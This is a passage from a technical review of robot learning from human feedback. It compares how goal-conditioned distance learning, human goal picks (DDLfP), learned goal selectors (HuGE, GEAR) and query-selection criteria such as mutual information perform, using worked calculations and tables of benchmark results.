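The gains are large where a task involves stitching or chance, but the last row is still close to total failure.

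Long distances remain difficult to estimate because the network must rely either on its own predictions or on recordings long enough to count the steps directly. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by counting the recorded steps to a randomly chosen waypoint and adding the network's estimate for the rest of the trip. With the triangle inequality built into the network, the method worked on simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps and let a real robot arm combine behaviours from separate recordings.

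*Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar mixture to camera images. For short gaps between states, the network learns the recorded step count. For longer gaps, it learns the step count of a recorded stretch plus its own estimate of the remaining distance. Training penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, which moves the estimated distances toward the faster trips in the data. On a block-pushing task, the estimated distance fell on 81% of recorded steps toward a later state. In control tests, the method ranked in the top two on five of six additional tasks, but in a point maze it succeeded only 11.3% of the time, compared with 28.7% for simple imitation of the recordings.

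A distance can also rank states by closeness without predicting the number of steps between them. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) trains such a distance on triples of states from one recording, requiring only that, of two states, the one nearer in time to the third get the smaller distance. This distance is the same in both directions, so it can't represent the difference between dropping a block and picking it up.

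### Counting the attempts that fail

Old recordings contain both failures and successes, and step-count regression discards the failures. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps them by using a technique from survival analysis, the statistics of the time until an event such as death. If an agent has not reached the goal after 1,000 steps, its travel time is unknown but longer than 1,000. The method uses such incomplete observations to estimate, for each future step, the probability that the agent still has not reached the goal.

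Bohlinger and Peters combine this with distance learning. Their network matches distances to measured travel times and assigns a distance of at least 1,000 steps to goals that the agent failed to reach, so a trap no longer gets an arbitrary value. The policy acts on predictions of when the agent will arrive and how long it will stay, while the distance serves only to organise the network's internal representation. In four simulated mazes, a four-legged robot reached its goal in at least 98% of episodes, compared with 34% to 92% for three competing methods.

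Staying at the goal needs separate attention. Without the prediction of time spent near the goal, a humanoid in the same study often arrived too fast and fell over, which reduced its final time at the goal by about 40%. Summed dynamical distance gives a policy some incentive to stay, since every step away from the goal adds a penalty, but only while the episode continues.

Contrastive methods have a similar bias toward successful trips. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan et al., 2026) shows that these methods choose relabelled goals only from states before a failure and give every episode the same total weight. An agent that falls after 10 steps therefore provides as much evidence of success as one that walks for 500. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two episodes should have weights of about 0.10 and 0.99.

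The correction trains a small extra network to predict the chance of surviving, using only the signal that a failure has ended the episode. Average time at the goal rose from 277 to 684 steps for a four-legged robot and from 22 to 266 for a humanoid. The share of episodes that reached the goal rose in seven of twelve tasks and fell in the other five, so some of the improvement came from staying upright and near the goal rather than from reaching it more often.

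Better treatment of failures does not help if the recordings contain almost no progress. Bohlinger and Peters report that both their method and survival reinforcement learning failed on simulated arm tasks in which the goal was an object's position, because the object rarely moved. They suggest adding the position of the gripper, which moves toward the object long before the object moves, to the goal. A camera image of a robot hand and a valve includes the fingers, so a distance network has something to learn from before the valve turns.

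## How much information does one pick carry?

In information theory, one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A pick from K options carries at most log₂ K bits, so a pick from eight carries at most 3 bits, as much as three such answers.

Hartikainen and colleagues used slates of five options in simulation and eleven on the robot hand, so a pick could carry at most 2.32 and 3.46 bits respectively. A two-way comparison can carry at most 1 bit. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes this as much less informative than a demonstration. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) explains that this is because a demonstration shows what the person does at every step, whereas a comparison yields one judgement about whole movements.

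The totals below are calculations from the published settings. Nobody measured them.

| Setting | Answers | Options | Most bits per answer | Most bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand, DDLfP | 10 | 11 | 3.46 | 35 |
| Simulated locomotion, DDLfP | 100 | 5 | 2.32 | 232 |
| Simulated locomotion, clip comparisons | 750 | 2 | 1 | 750 |

The last row shows the method of Christiano and colleagues, which Hartikainen and colleagues ran for comparison. It used 7.5 times as many queries as DDLfP but at most 3.2 times as many bits, so comparing query counts exaggerates the difference in information used.

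The real totals are probably well below these upper bounds because later answers partly repeat what earlier ones revealed. In the locomotion tasks, the simulated user always picked the state that was furthest along in the desired direction. A program that had inferred this rule could have predicted every later answer, and a predictable answer carries no information. DDLfP doesn't infer the rule, so it still needs new answers from the user.

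In the earlier example of a valve with 36 possible positions, naming one position takes 5.2 bits, and ranking them all from best to worst takes 138 bits.

### The cost of wrong answers

A ceiling of log₂ K assumes that all answers are equally likely and that the user never makes a mistake. Mutual information drops both assumptions. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

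If G is the user's goal and A is the answer, the mutual information between them is

I(G; A) = H(G) − H(G | A) = H(A) − H(A | G)

The first version is the uncertainty about the goal before the answer, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The second is the uncertainty about the answer, minus the part that comes from the user's inconsistency. It gives the same number and is easier to calculate.

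Suppose a slate has five equally likely options, and the user picks the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The pick's entropy is 2.32 bits. Given the goal, the remaining entropy is 0.8 · log₂(1/0.8) + 4 · 0.05 · log₂(1/0.05) = 1.12 bits. The pick therefore carries 1.20 bits of information about the goal, about half the maximum.

| Query | Right answers | Ceiling | Information carried |
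|---|---|---|---|
| 2 options | 90% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 5 options | 80% | 2.32 bits | 1.20 bits |
| 11 options | 80% | 3.46 bits | 2.07 bits |

An error rate of one in ten removes almost half the information in a two-way answer. The loss is this large because the program can't identify which answers are wrong, so it has to treat every answer as slightly unreliable.

Errors lose less information when they are predictable. If the five-option user's mistakes always go to one particular neighbour of the best option, the pick carries 1.60 bits instead of 1.20. The value for real users is probably somewhere in between, since people are more likely to confuse similar pictures than very different ones.

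### Why information was probably not the limit on the robot

If only the valve's angle matters, to the nearest degree, identifying one of 360 angles takes about 8.5 bits, and three ideal eleven-way picks can carry 10.4 bits. The first slate would show eleven evenly spaced angles, about 33 degrees apart. The second would divide the 33 degrees around the user's pick into eleven parts of 3 degrees each, and the third would narrow the angle to within a degree. With the error rate in the table above, the user would need at least five picks.

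The real run had ten picks, so by this count it had more information than it needed. But the ideal scheme requires pictures of the valve at every angle, and a DDLfP slate can show only states the hand has already reached.

In the invented run from earlier, for example, the first slate contained angles from −10 to 30 degrees. Suppose the program had assigned equal probability to every goal from 0 to 180 degrees. The option nearest to any goal beyond 22.5 degrees was 30, so there was an 87.5% chance that the user would pick it. The pick would then have carried only about 0.77 bits.

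The user's pick hardly narrowed down the final goal, but it was still useful because it gave the hand a better position to practise from. More questions at that point would not have helped much, since the hand first had to reach new positions.

The user also supplies very little of the goal's content. A picked image consists of 3,072 numbers, or 24,576 bits at the usual 8 bits each. The robot's camera recorded all of them, while the user's pick carried at most 3.46 bits.

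### Choosing informative questions

A program can make better use of a person's time by choosing what to ask. Active querying methods keep a probability for each reward function or goal the user might have in mind. They search for the query whose answer they expect to be most useful, ask it and update the probabilities. Finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable in general, so most methods look only one query ahead.

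Volume removal is a popular method for choosing queries. After each answer, the program multiplies the probability of each candidate reward by the chance that a user with that reward would have given that answer. This shrinks the total probability, and the program chooses the query with the largest expected shrinkage.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found that this method has a basic flaw because it gives the highest possible score to a query with identical options. To see why, suppose the valve's goal position is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 180 degrees, and the user follows the noisy choice model with β = 1, where a position's value is minus its distance from the goal divided by 30.

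| Options shown | Expected volume removed | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 90° and 90° | 50% | 0 bits |
| 89° and 91° | 50% | 0.0008 bits |
| 45° and 135° | 50% | 0.53 bits |

Volume removal depends only on how evenly the program predicts the answers will split, and it predicts an even split for all three queries. Mutual information also subtracts the user's own uncertainty, so it is close to zero for the first two queries, where the user is more or less guessing. Bıyık and colleagues (2020) give an example of such a query, in which a car asks whether it should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

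Volume removal nevertheless works fairly well in practice. According to the 2019 paper, this is because the search usually gets stuck on another query before it finds the useless one.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria on four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly generated users for each. Reward learning was faster with mutual information on all four. Users also gave fewer wrong answers with it, averaging 2.8 to 3.5 depending on the task, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal.

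The 2019 paper included a proof that choosing queries one at a time by mutual information comes close to the best possible sequence. The 2020 paper says this is not guaranteed, because the proof's condition does not cover questions that depend on earlier answers. The experimental results don't rely on the proof.

### Information that matters for behaviour

An informative query can still waste time, because many differences between rewards don't affect what a robot should do. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food and can ask how much a person likes each item. It has time for only one of two routes. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward would ask about all four.

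Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. Their method chooses the query expected to leave the remaining plausible rewards in closest agreement, by a measure the designer selects. One such measure is whether two rewards predict the same answers to a set of comparisons.

One of their experiments resembles eliciting a goal state. A simulated robot arm has to feed a patient, and the only unknown is where to hold the spoon. The program asks about movements of one type of arm, then applies what it learns to another. All three versions of the method did better than maximising mutual information. The improvement across the experiments was up to 85%, but the rewards had to transfer to a new setting, which puts ordinary mutual information at a particular disadvantage. The gain could be much smaller for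 a single robot that learns and works in the same place.

### Starting from a better belief

The quality of the questions also depends on the initial belief. Bıyık and colleagues (2020) build this belief from demonstrations. They prove that, under their model of the user, collecting demonstrations before asking questions gives at least as much information as the reverse order, because the program can then ask about whatever the demonstrations left uncertain.

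But people neglect some parts of a task when they demonstrate it. The program may then be confident about something false and use its first questions to correct the error. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) propose a program that first identifies which features of the task the demonstrations taught poorly, such as how far a coffee cup should stay from a person. The program then discards what it had inferred about those features and keeps the rest. Most of the remaining uncertainty is now about those features, so the most informative questions are too.

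In two simulated scenes with a seven-joint arm, a better initial belief improved the average reward over the baseline by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain in any configuration was 30.8%, after four queries. The baseline also chose its questions by mutual information, so these results don't show how much choosing questions improves on asking random ones.

Merker and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people, who answered ten queries per task. The corrected belief significantly improved the learned reward, as did an explanation that told people which feature to focus on, and the two worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. However, the program was given the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test what happens when that list is wrong. In simulation, misidentifying a feature made the initial reward estimate worse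 until enough answers corrected it.

### Good options also make good questions

In DDLfP, the user's pick from a slate provides information, and the picked state immediately becomes the goal. These two functions could conflict if the most promising goals made uninformative questions.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that there is no such conflict under fairly general assumptions. They studied recommender systems that show the user a set of k products. A set's value as a recommendation is the expected value of the user's favourite product in it. Its value as a question is the expected value of the best single product the system could recommend after hearing the answer. Under their assumptions, the best set to recommend is also the best question to ask.

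The argument, which Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, summarise, has two steps for a user who makes no mistakes:

1. After any answer, the system can simply recommend the product the user picked. A set is therefore worth at least as much as a question as it is as a recommendation.
2. Take any question, and replace each option with the product that the system would recommend if the user picked that option. The new set is worth at least as much as a recommendation as the old one was as a question. So no question can be worth more than the best set of recommendations.

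For the valve, suppose the options are initially 89° and 91°. If the user makes no mistakes, their pick reveals which half of the range contains the goal, and the system would then recommend 45° or 135°, which is 22.5° from the goal on average. But the original options are bad recommendations, because the closer one is 44° from the goal on average. The replacement step turns them into 45° and 135°, which reveal the same information, are good recommendations, and are much easier to tell apart.

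The result also mostly holds when users make mistakes. *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (2020) covers two models of noisy answers, including the exponential one used here. Under that model, the best recommendations are close to the best question but not always identical to it. The theorem applies only to choosing a single question, so a different slate could be better as the first of several.

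The equivalence also saves computing time. In one test with 506 products, exact search took two weeks to find the best question and two days to find the best recommendations. An approximate method that repeats the replacement step took 0.05 seconds.

DDLfP shows recent outcomes rather than choosing its slates this way, and it maintains no probability distribution over possible goals. The theorem suggests that a better slate would contain varied states, each the best available for some plausible goal. Showing the states with the highest expected values is usually a poor substitute, because these states tend to resemble each other, as recent outcomes often do.

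It is unclear how much DDLfP would gain from better slates, because Hartikainen and colleagues did not test other ways of filling them. Early in training, it would probably not gain much. In the invented run, an ideal choice from all the positions up to 30 degrees could have raised the information in the first pick only from 0.77 bits to about 1.2. Later, when the hand can reach most angles, there are more positions to choose from. But an active method would then need a model of the user and a way to judge which camera images differ in ways that matter, neither of which DDLfP requires.

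### How large should the slate be?

Doubling the size of a slate adds only one bit to the maximum information a pick can carry, but it roughly doubles the number of pictures to look at. A careful user who compares each option with the best one so far needs K − 1 comparisons for K options, so a slate of two is the most efficient per comparison.

Each query also takes a fixed amount of time, because the user has to stop what they are doing and look at the screen. The table below assumes, for illustration, that this takes 10 seconds and that each option adds one second.

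| Options | Most bits | Bits per comparison | Time | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12 s | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 0.58 | 15 s | 9.3 |
| 11 | 3.46 | 0.35 | 21 s | 9.9 |
| 22 | 4.46 | 0.21 | 32 s | 8.4 |
| 50 | 5.64 | 0.12 | 60 s | 5.6 |

With these numbers, the best slate size is about nine. Without a fixed burden per query, it would be three. The robot's ten queries came over four hours, about 24 minutes apart, so each interruption probably bothered the user more than a few extra pictures did, which favours a fairly large slate. Still images also make a larger slate practical, since a person can take in a row of them at a glance but has to watch video clips one by one.

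Christiano and colleagues put the time per clip comparison at three to five seconds. If each comparison gives one bit, a pick from eleven gives the same information per second if it takes roughly 10 to 17 seconds. That seems plausible for a row of small images, but Hartikainen and colleagues did not report how long the picks took.

Results differ on how much larger sets help. Siivola and colleagues concluded in 2021 that showing more than two alternatives brought limited improvement. *qEUBO* (2023), which presents a method for choosing queries when a program searches for the option a person likes best, reports a significant benefit from doing so. In DDLfP, a larger set is also more likely to include a state that improves on the current goal.

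A user could also provide more information by ranking the whole slate. A full ranking of eleven options carries up to 25 bits, about seven times as much as a pick. But most of those bits would describe the order of states the user doesn't want, and DDLfP needs only the best one.

The similarity of the options probably matters as much as their number. Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 people about two simulated tasks and 12 people about a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 two-way questions per task in random order, half chosen by volume removal and half by mutual information. People rated the mutual-information questions as easier on all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not tell apart. In simulation, adding an "about equal" answer cut wrong answers by more than half for both methods.

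In the study by Merker and colleagues, explaining what to look for also made questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, although some participants disliked having to focus on one feature when they cared about several. Answering questions was far less physically demanding than guiding a robot by hand, which a separate group had done (3.8 compared with 31.7), but the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant. Both this study and the 2019 one used only two options per question, so neither shows how quickly the effort grows with a longer slate.

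At some point another question is no longer worth the user's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each query from its expected information, and prove that the program should stop once every available query has a negative total. Someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth. The proof also assumes that the program will have the same questions to choose from later. This isn't true in DDLfP, where the current slate may not be worth showing, but another hour of practice may produce one that contains the valve at exactly the right angle.

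## Should each pick set the goal directly or train a model of the user's choices?

DDLfP uses only the user's latest pick and ignores the options the user passed over. A program could instead save every answer and fit a model to all of them, which would let it evaluate states the user has never seen. Torne and colleagues based their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), on this idea.

HuGE also uses a different question. The program has the goal from the start, such as a finished tower of blocks, and asks the user which of two states is closer to it. The user's answers therefore supply the measure of distance to the goal, whereas in DDLfP the user supplies the goal and the robot's step counts measure the distance.

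### Fitting the goal selector

The goal selector is a neural network f(s, g) that estimates how far state s is from goal g. Torne and colleagues fit it with the Bradley-Terry model. The predicted probability that a person calls state a closer than state b is

P(a over b) = exp(−f(a, g)) / [exp(−f(a, g)) + exp(−f(b, g))]

Training minimises a loss that adds up over all the answers so far:

L = −Σ log P(chosen state over rejected state)

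Suppose the network assigns a distance of 2 to the chosen state and 3 to the rejected one. It gives the person's answer a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the distances were swapped, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training therefore lowers the distance f for the chosen state and raises it for the rejected one. The loss in the HuGE paper lacks the minus signs in front of f, but the surrounding text treats f as a distance.

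Only differences between values matter in this model, so a value of 2 doesn't mean two steps, as it would in DDLfP, but the selector can still rank states.

### Sampling a state to explore from

Before each episode, the program draws one state from all those the robot has visited. The probability of drawing s is

p(s) = exp(−α·f(s, g)) / Σ exp(−α·f(s′, g))

where the sum covers every visited state s′. The robot travels to s and then acts at random, and any new states it finds become candidates for later episodes.

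The parameter α sets how much the program relies on the selector. It plays the same role as β in the model of noisy choice, so at α = 0 every visited state is equally likely to be chosen. Torne and colleagues call α a temperature, but a higher α makes the choice less random, the opposite of the usual convention.

The right value depends on how many old states there are. Suppose the robot has visited 1,000 states, of which 10 are in a newly discovered room at a distance of 1 and 990 are in older rooms at a distance of 3.

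| α | Chance of exploring from the new room |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 80.3% |
| 5 | 99.6% |

At α = 1, the robot would spend 93% of its episodes in the older rooms because they contain many more states. But if the selector wrongly ranks a dead end first, a high α sends the robot there nearly every time. A lower α limits the damage from such mistakes but slows exploration when the ranking is right.

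Torne and colleagues tested how well the robot can progress without new answers by stopping the selector's training at different points in a simulated four-room task. The earlier they stopped, the longer the policy took to learn, but it still learned to reach the goal. They attribute this partly to the selector, but also to random exploration and the small chance of sampling the final goal, so the test does not isolate how well the selector generalizes to unfamiliar rooms.

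### Why the policy does not train on the selector's score

HuGE uses people's answers only to decide where to explore. The policy is goal-conditioned, and it learns by imitating the robot's own recordings, with no reward at all. If the robot was in state sₜ, took action aₜ and was in state sₜ₊ₕ some steps later, the program treats aₜ as a good action for getting from the first state to the second. Training maximises

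log π(aₜ | sₜ, g = sₜ₊ₕ)

over all such pairs. This is hindsight relabelling again, now applied to imitation. One 50-step episode provides 1,275 examples, whether or not it went anywhere near the real goal.

HuGE keeps the score out of this step because a score fitted to imperfect answers can be high in places other than the goal. A policy that maximises the score may go to one of those places and stay there. In one four-rooms test with very unreliable simulated answers, the selector gave high scores to three separate places, only one of which was the goal. HuGE explored around all three and learned to reach each one. When the program then commanded the real goal, the policy could go there.

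Results on a block-stacking task give some support for this design. A simulated user made comparisons based on a hand-written score, and HuGE learned to stack the blocks from them. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm that received the same score as its reward ended about as far from the goal as it did with a sparse reward. But the two methods learn in different ways, so how they used the score may not explain the whole difference.

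This objection applies less to DDLfP than to methods that fit a reward to human answers. DDLfP shapes its reward using step counts, so a bad pick sets the wrong goal but doesn't create false peaks in the reward on the way to the right one.

Imitation has its own weakness, because the policy copies whatever the robot did. A detour and a direct route both end at the relabelled goal, and the formula above doesn't favour the direct one. Standing still is a worse problem, because if the recordings contain many steps in the same place, the policy learns to get stuck there. This is another reason for HuGE to start its random actions immediately. HuGE also removes redundant steps from the recordings.

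### The comparison with direct picking

In the four-rooms task, a point starts in the bottom right room and must go through the other two rooms to reach the top right one. Torne and colleagues counted how many labels HuGE needed to succeed, and compared this with the number needed by a version of dynamical distance learning (DDL) that uses the human-selected state directly as the goal. A simulated user answered the queries.

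The goal selector reduced the number of labels by 40% with queries every 15 or 100 episodes, and by 59% with queries every 500. Direct picking also became unreliable at longer intervals, failing in 2 of 4 runs at 100 episodes and in 3 of 4 at 500. At the longest interval, the robot practises for up to 25,000 steps around one chosen state before anyone can change the goal.

These percentages are rough. A run that never succeeds has no label count, so the 59% presumably comes from the single direct-picking run that worked. It is also unclear how many states the user chose from for each answer in the direct version. If the user picked the best of five, the selector's reduction in feedback would be larger in bits than in labels.

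Torne and colleagues then compared the methods on six simulated tasks, again with a simulated user. Two are navigation tasks, and in a third a robot arm pushes a puck around two walls. In the kitchen task, an arm has to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in order. In block stacking, it has to put three blocks in the right order, and in Bandu it builds a castle-like structure from four pieces. The table shows the average final distance to the goal over four runs. Each task has its own unit, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

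| Task | HuGE | HuGE with a perfect selector | Direct picks (DDL) | Reward fitted to comparisons | Relabelling without human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8.54 | 18.5 | 29.6 |
| Pusher | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 1.06 | 11.28 | 3.43 | 11.72 |
| Block stacking | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Bandu | 0.36 | 1.00 | 12.63 | 12.54 | 12.87 |

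Direct picks helped in the two navigation tasks. In the maze, the standard deviation across runs was 10.6, larger than the average distance from the goal, so some runs probably got close to the goal. In the kitchen and Bandu tasks, agents trained with direct picks ended almost as far from the goal as agents trained by relabelling with no human guidance, and in block stacking they ended further away.

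A large part of this gap probably comes from how HuGE trains its policy and explores, rather than from its goal selector. The "perfect selector" column uses no model of the user's answers. Its program always sends the robot to the visited state that is truly closest to the goal, as if a user picked the best state every time, and it did about as well as HuGE. A cleaner test would combine occasional direct picks with HuGE's policy training. The four-rooms comparison may have been such a test, since Torne and colleagues labelled the baseline "DDL-like" in an earlier write-up, but the published description doesn't make this clear.

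Torne and colleagues also ran both HuGE and the competing method themselves. They used the same training settings for DDL on all six tasks, whereas Hartikainen and colleagues tuned the distance network separately for each of theirs. Hartikainen and colleagues had not reported success on any of the six tasks, and Torne and colleagues write that they generally made the benchmarks harder to show the benefits of their method. The results are good evidence that HuGE can learn long sequences of manipulation, but weaker evidence about how well a carefully tuned DDLfP would do on the same tasks.

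### When nobody resets the robot

HuGE assumes that every episode begins from the same kind of starting position, which has to be restored between attempts on a real robot. In one HuGE experiment, a mechanism pulled socks back to their corners, and in another, the robot arm followed a script to wipe a drawing board.

Without resets, the goal selector can recommend a state that the robot has no way of reaching from where it is. A wheeled robot behind a sofa may have visited a promising spot near the door, but only on trips that began on the other side of the room. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, add a filter for this problem. Their system, GEAR, alternates between travelling to the goal and travelling back to the start, and it chooses intermediate goals along the way:

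1. It draws a batch of states that the robot has visited.
2. It discards those that seem unreachable from the current state.
3. It samples one of the rest, favouring states that the goal selector places close to the current destination.
4. After five steps, it chooses again. If no candidate passes the filter, the robot acts at random.

The filter uses a density model p(s, g′) to estimate how often the recordings contain state s followed later by state g′. A candidate g′ passes if this density is above a threshold. The policy learned by imitating recorded trips, so it should be able to repeat the kinds that appear often. When the robot is in an unusual place, the density is low for almost every candidate, so the robot moves randomly instead.

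In a navigation task where the program counted trips in a table, setting the threshold to 5 worked better than 1, 10 or 20. A low threshold presumably admits states the robot can't reach, while a high one excludes newly discovered states it has reached only a few times.

Balsells and colleagues tested GEAR on four simulated tasks without resets. It learned all four and did significantly better than HuGE, which often chose unreachable goals that left the robot trapped. In the pushing task, GEAR's robot reached a much larger share of its intermediate goals, even though it had only five steps to reach each one, while HuGE's robot had a whole episode. Largely the same team built both systems, so the testers' unfamiliarity with the baseline is less of a concern here than in the comparison with DDL.

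They acknowledge that density is a valid stand-in for reachability only in a small set of quasistatic systems, roughly those that move slowly and stay put when the robot stops. GEAR also still needed some human help. In a real pushing task, someone had to nudge the object out of a corner about every 30 minutes.

### What each design asks of the user

DDLfP needs no picture of the finished task, and the user can change their mind at the next query. A classifier-based method that Hartikainen and colleagues ran on the same valve needed 20 pictures of the finished task before training began.

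In HuGE, someone must give the program the goal and show it to the people who answer. The interface marks the two states in blue and red and the goal in green. For the kitchen task, participants also read a description of the three steps and watched a video of a successful run. Supplying the goal takes little effort in simulation, but on a real robot it may mean arranging the scene by hand, which DDLfP avoids. GEAR needs two targets because the robot must also return to the start.

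A large advantage of showing the goal is that strangers can answer. Balsells and colleagues recruited people online and mixed four questions with known answers into each set of 12. In one experiment, they excluded 12 of 78 participants for not meeting their requirements. Nobody could check a DDLfP user this way if only that user knows the goal.

The newer designs also require less of the user at any particular moment. People can decline to judge a pair, and HuGE continues training if nobody answers within 30 seconds. A DDLfP robot could also keep practising while it waits, but only toward its current goal.

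On real robots, however, both newer systems started from demonstrations, five for HuGE and about ten for GEAR. HuGE also trains its goal selector on its demonstrations, assuming that later states are closer to the goal. A demonstration with n steps provides n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. In a drawing task with 12-step episodes, five full-length demonstrations would provide 390 comparisons, while the person who answered queries during training provided 150.

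Once the program has a goal and some demonstrations, it may not need human comparisons. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* describes an agent that also travels to an intermediate goal before exploring. The agent chooses goals that suit its current abilities, and it explores with a policy that imitates the demonstrations rather than with random actions.

A single known goal can also guide exploration, as in the earlier example of the block and the bin. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) examines how this happens in a similar task with a simulated arm. Early in training, the arm moved toward places that its network represented as similar to the goal. As it kept visiting them, their similarity to the goal fell, and the arm moved on to new places. The learned similarity guided exploration much as a goal selector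 would, but without human answers. This doesn't work for every method, however. Relabelling alone failed on all six HuGE tasks despite having the goal.

Human judgement is harder to replace when the goal exists only in the user's head. In that case, a program could use each pick both to set the goal and to train a model of the user's choices. A pick from eleven options implies ten comparisons, because the user preferred the chosen state to each of the others. Ten picks would give 100 comparisons, enough to start fitting a selector that scores states without taking a goal as input. Between queries, the robot could then move on to new states that the selector scores highly, and nobody would have to prepare a target. Neither team tried this, and 100 overlapping comparisons may be too few to train a network that works from camera images.

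## How many queries did robots and simulated tasks need?

Hartikainen and colleagues tested DDLfP on the valve task with a real robot and on four simulated tasks. They used ten picks for the valve task, 100 for each simulated running robot and one for a balancing task. Other methods have used from 25 to tens of thousands of answers, but few of these numbers are directly comparable because the tasks, robots and prior data differed.

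### The valve on a real hand

Hartikainen and colleagues trained the hand in two setups, one using low-dimensional readings of the hand and valve and the other using only camera images. In both, a human operator made ten picks during the first half of an eight-hour run.

Eight hours contain at most 1,440 episodes, and the operator saw the final states of 100 of them, or about 7%.

The measure of success was the angle between the valve and its target at the end of an episode. Hartikainen and colleagues compared DDLfP with two other ways of specifying the task on the same robot:

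- A hand-written shaped reward based on the true state of the task. The learning algorithm was soft actor-critic, which also trains the policy in DDLfP, so the main difference was the reward.
- VICE (variational inverse control with events), the classifier-based method that starts from 20 pictures of the finished task.

DDLfP performed about as well as both, whether it learned from readings or from images. Matching the shaped reward is more striking, because that reward requires measuring the valve's angle at every step, whereas DDLfP had only the images and ten picks.

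The comparison with VICE is weaker evidence about human effort. Ten picks are fewer than 20 pictures, but a valve is about the easiest object to photograph in its finished state. Someone turns it to 180 degrees and photographs it with the fingers in various positions. Picks should save more effort on a task like stacking blocks, where the user would have to build the stack for each picture, but Hartikainen and colleagues did not test such a task.

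The operator made ten picks, but that may not be the smallest number that works. Hartikainen and colleagues fixed the schedule in advance and did not report runs with five or 20 picks. The count also excludes tuning the distance network, which requires some measure of success.

The valve is an easy task for this method in other ways too. Progress depends only on the valve's angle, from 0 to 180 degrees, so the operator can rank the pictures at a glance. Random finger movements can nudge the valve forward, and a final picture shows everything the operator needs to judge the result. The experiment shows that a few picks can replace a sensor and a formula on a real robot that learns from images, but it can't show how the number of picks grows when a task has several stages or when the robot must first do something that seems to take it further from the goal.

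### Simulated running and balancing

The simulated tests used four standard benchmark robots. Hopper has one leg, HalfCheetah has two and Ant has four, and all three must run forward. The double pendulum is a jointed pole that must stay balanced on a cart. Hartikainen and colleagues compared DDLfP with the clip-comparison method of Christiano and colleagues, which received 750 queries on each task.

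| Robot | Picks in DDLfP | Clip comparisons | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 1 | 750 | DDLfP |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 750 | DDLfP |
| Ant | 100 | 750 | DDLfP, but see below |
| Hopper | 100 | 750 | not DDLfP |

Where DDLfP did better, it learned faster and reached a higher final score. The claim about Ant may rest on a partial curve, because that run was unfinished when Hartikainen and colleagues submitted the paper. They planned to include the complete curve in the final version, but the version published at the ICLR conference in 2020 still has a note that the run is in progress.

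The paper does not explain the Hopper exception. One possibility is that the robot is sometimes falling forward in the state with the most forward progress. A one-legged robot falls easily, and a policy trained to reach such a state could learn to dive instead of hop.

DDLfP learned faster partly because it used soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience, while the clip-comparison method used an on-policy algorithm, which can't. To allow for this, Hartikainen and colleagues also plotted the clip-comparison method's final score after 20 million steps, compared with up to 5 million for DDLfP. This makes the comparison of final scores fairer, but an on-policy algorithm may also settle at a lower score. Training both methods with soft actor-critic would have shown how much of the gap came from the difference in human feedback.

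DDLfP probably needs fewer answers even after allowing for the extra information in each pick. When Christiano and colleagues replaced their clips with single frames, they found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. A DDLfP pick is also a single frame, yet 100 picks were enough. This is likely because DDLfP users only have to indicate a destination, while fitting a reward requires enough answers to work out which states and movements are valuable.

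The double pendulum starts in its goal state, and it may not have needed even the single pick, because the version of the method that sets its own distant goals also learned to balance the pole. The episode ends early if the pole falls, so the robot can reach the most distant states only by keeping it upright.

### A simulated user is not a person

The program that made the picks in these simulations never misjudged which robot was furthest forward. A person would have to judge the distance from pictures, which is harder when two robots end up a few centimetres apart.

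Christiano and colleagues tested human and simulated users on clip comparisons. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated ones. If the same held for picks, a person would need between 100 and 200 of them for a running robot. This estimate is rough because each result with human answers came from a single run.

On the Ant task, the robot learned better from people's answers than from the simulated user's. The instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this turned out to help it learn. The benchmark's reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. A simulated user can only choose between clips using the score someone wrote for it, so it can make a task look harder than it would be with a sensible person answering.

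### Success labels on a real arm

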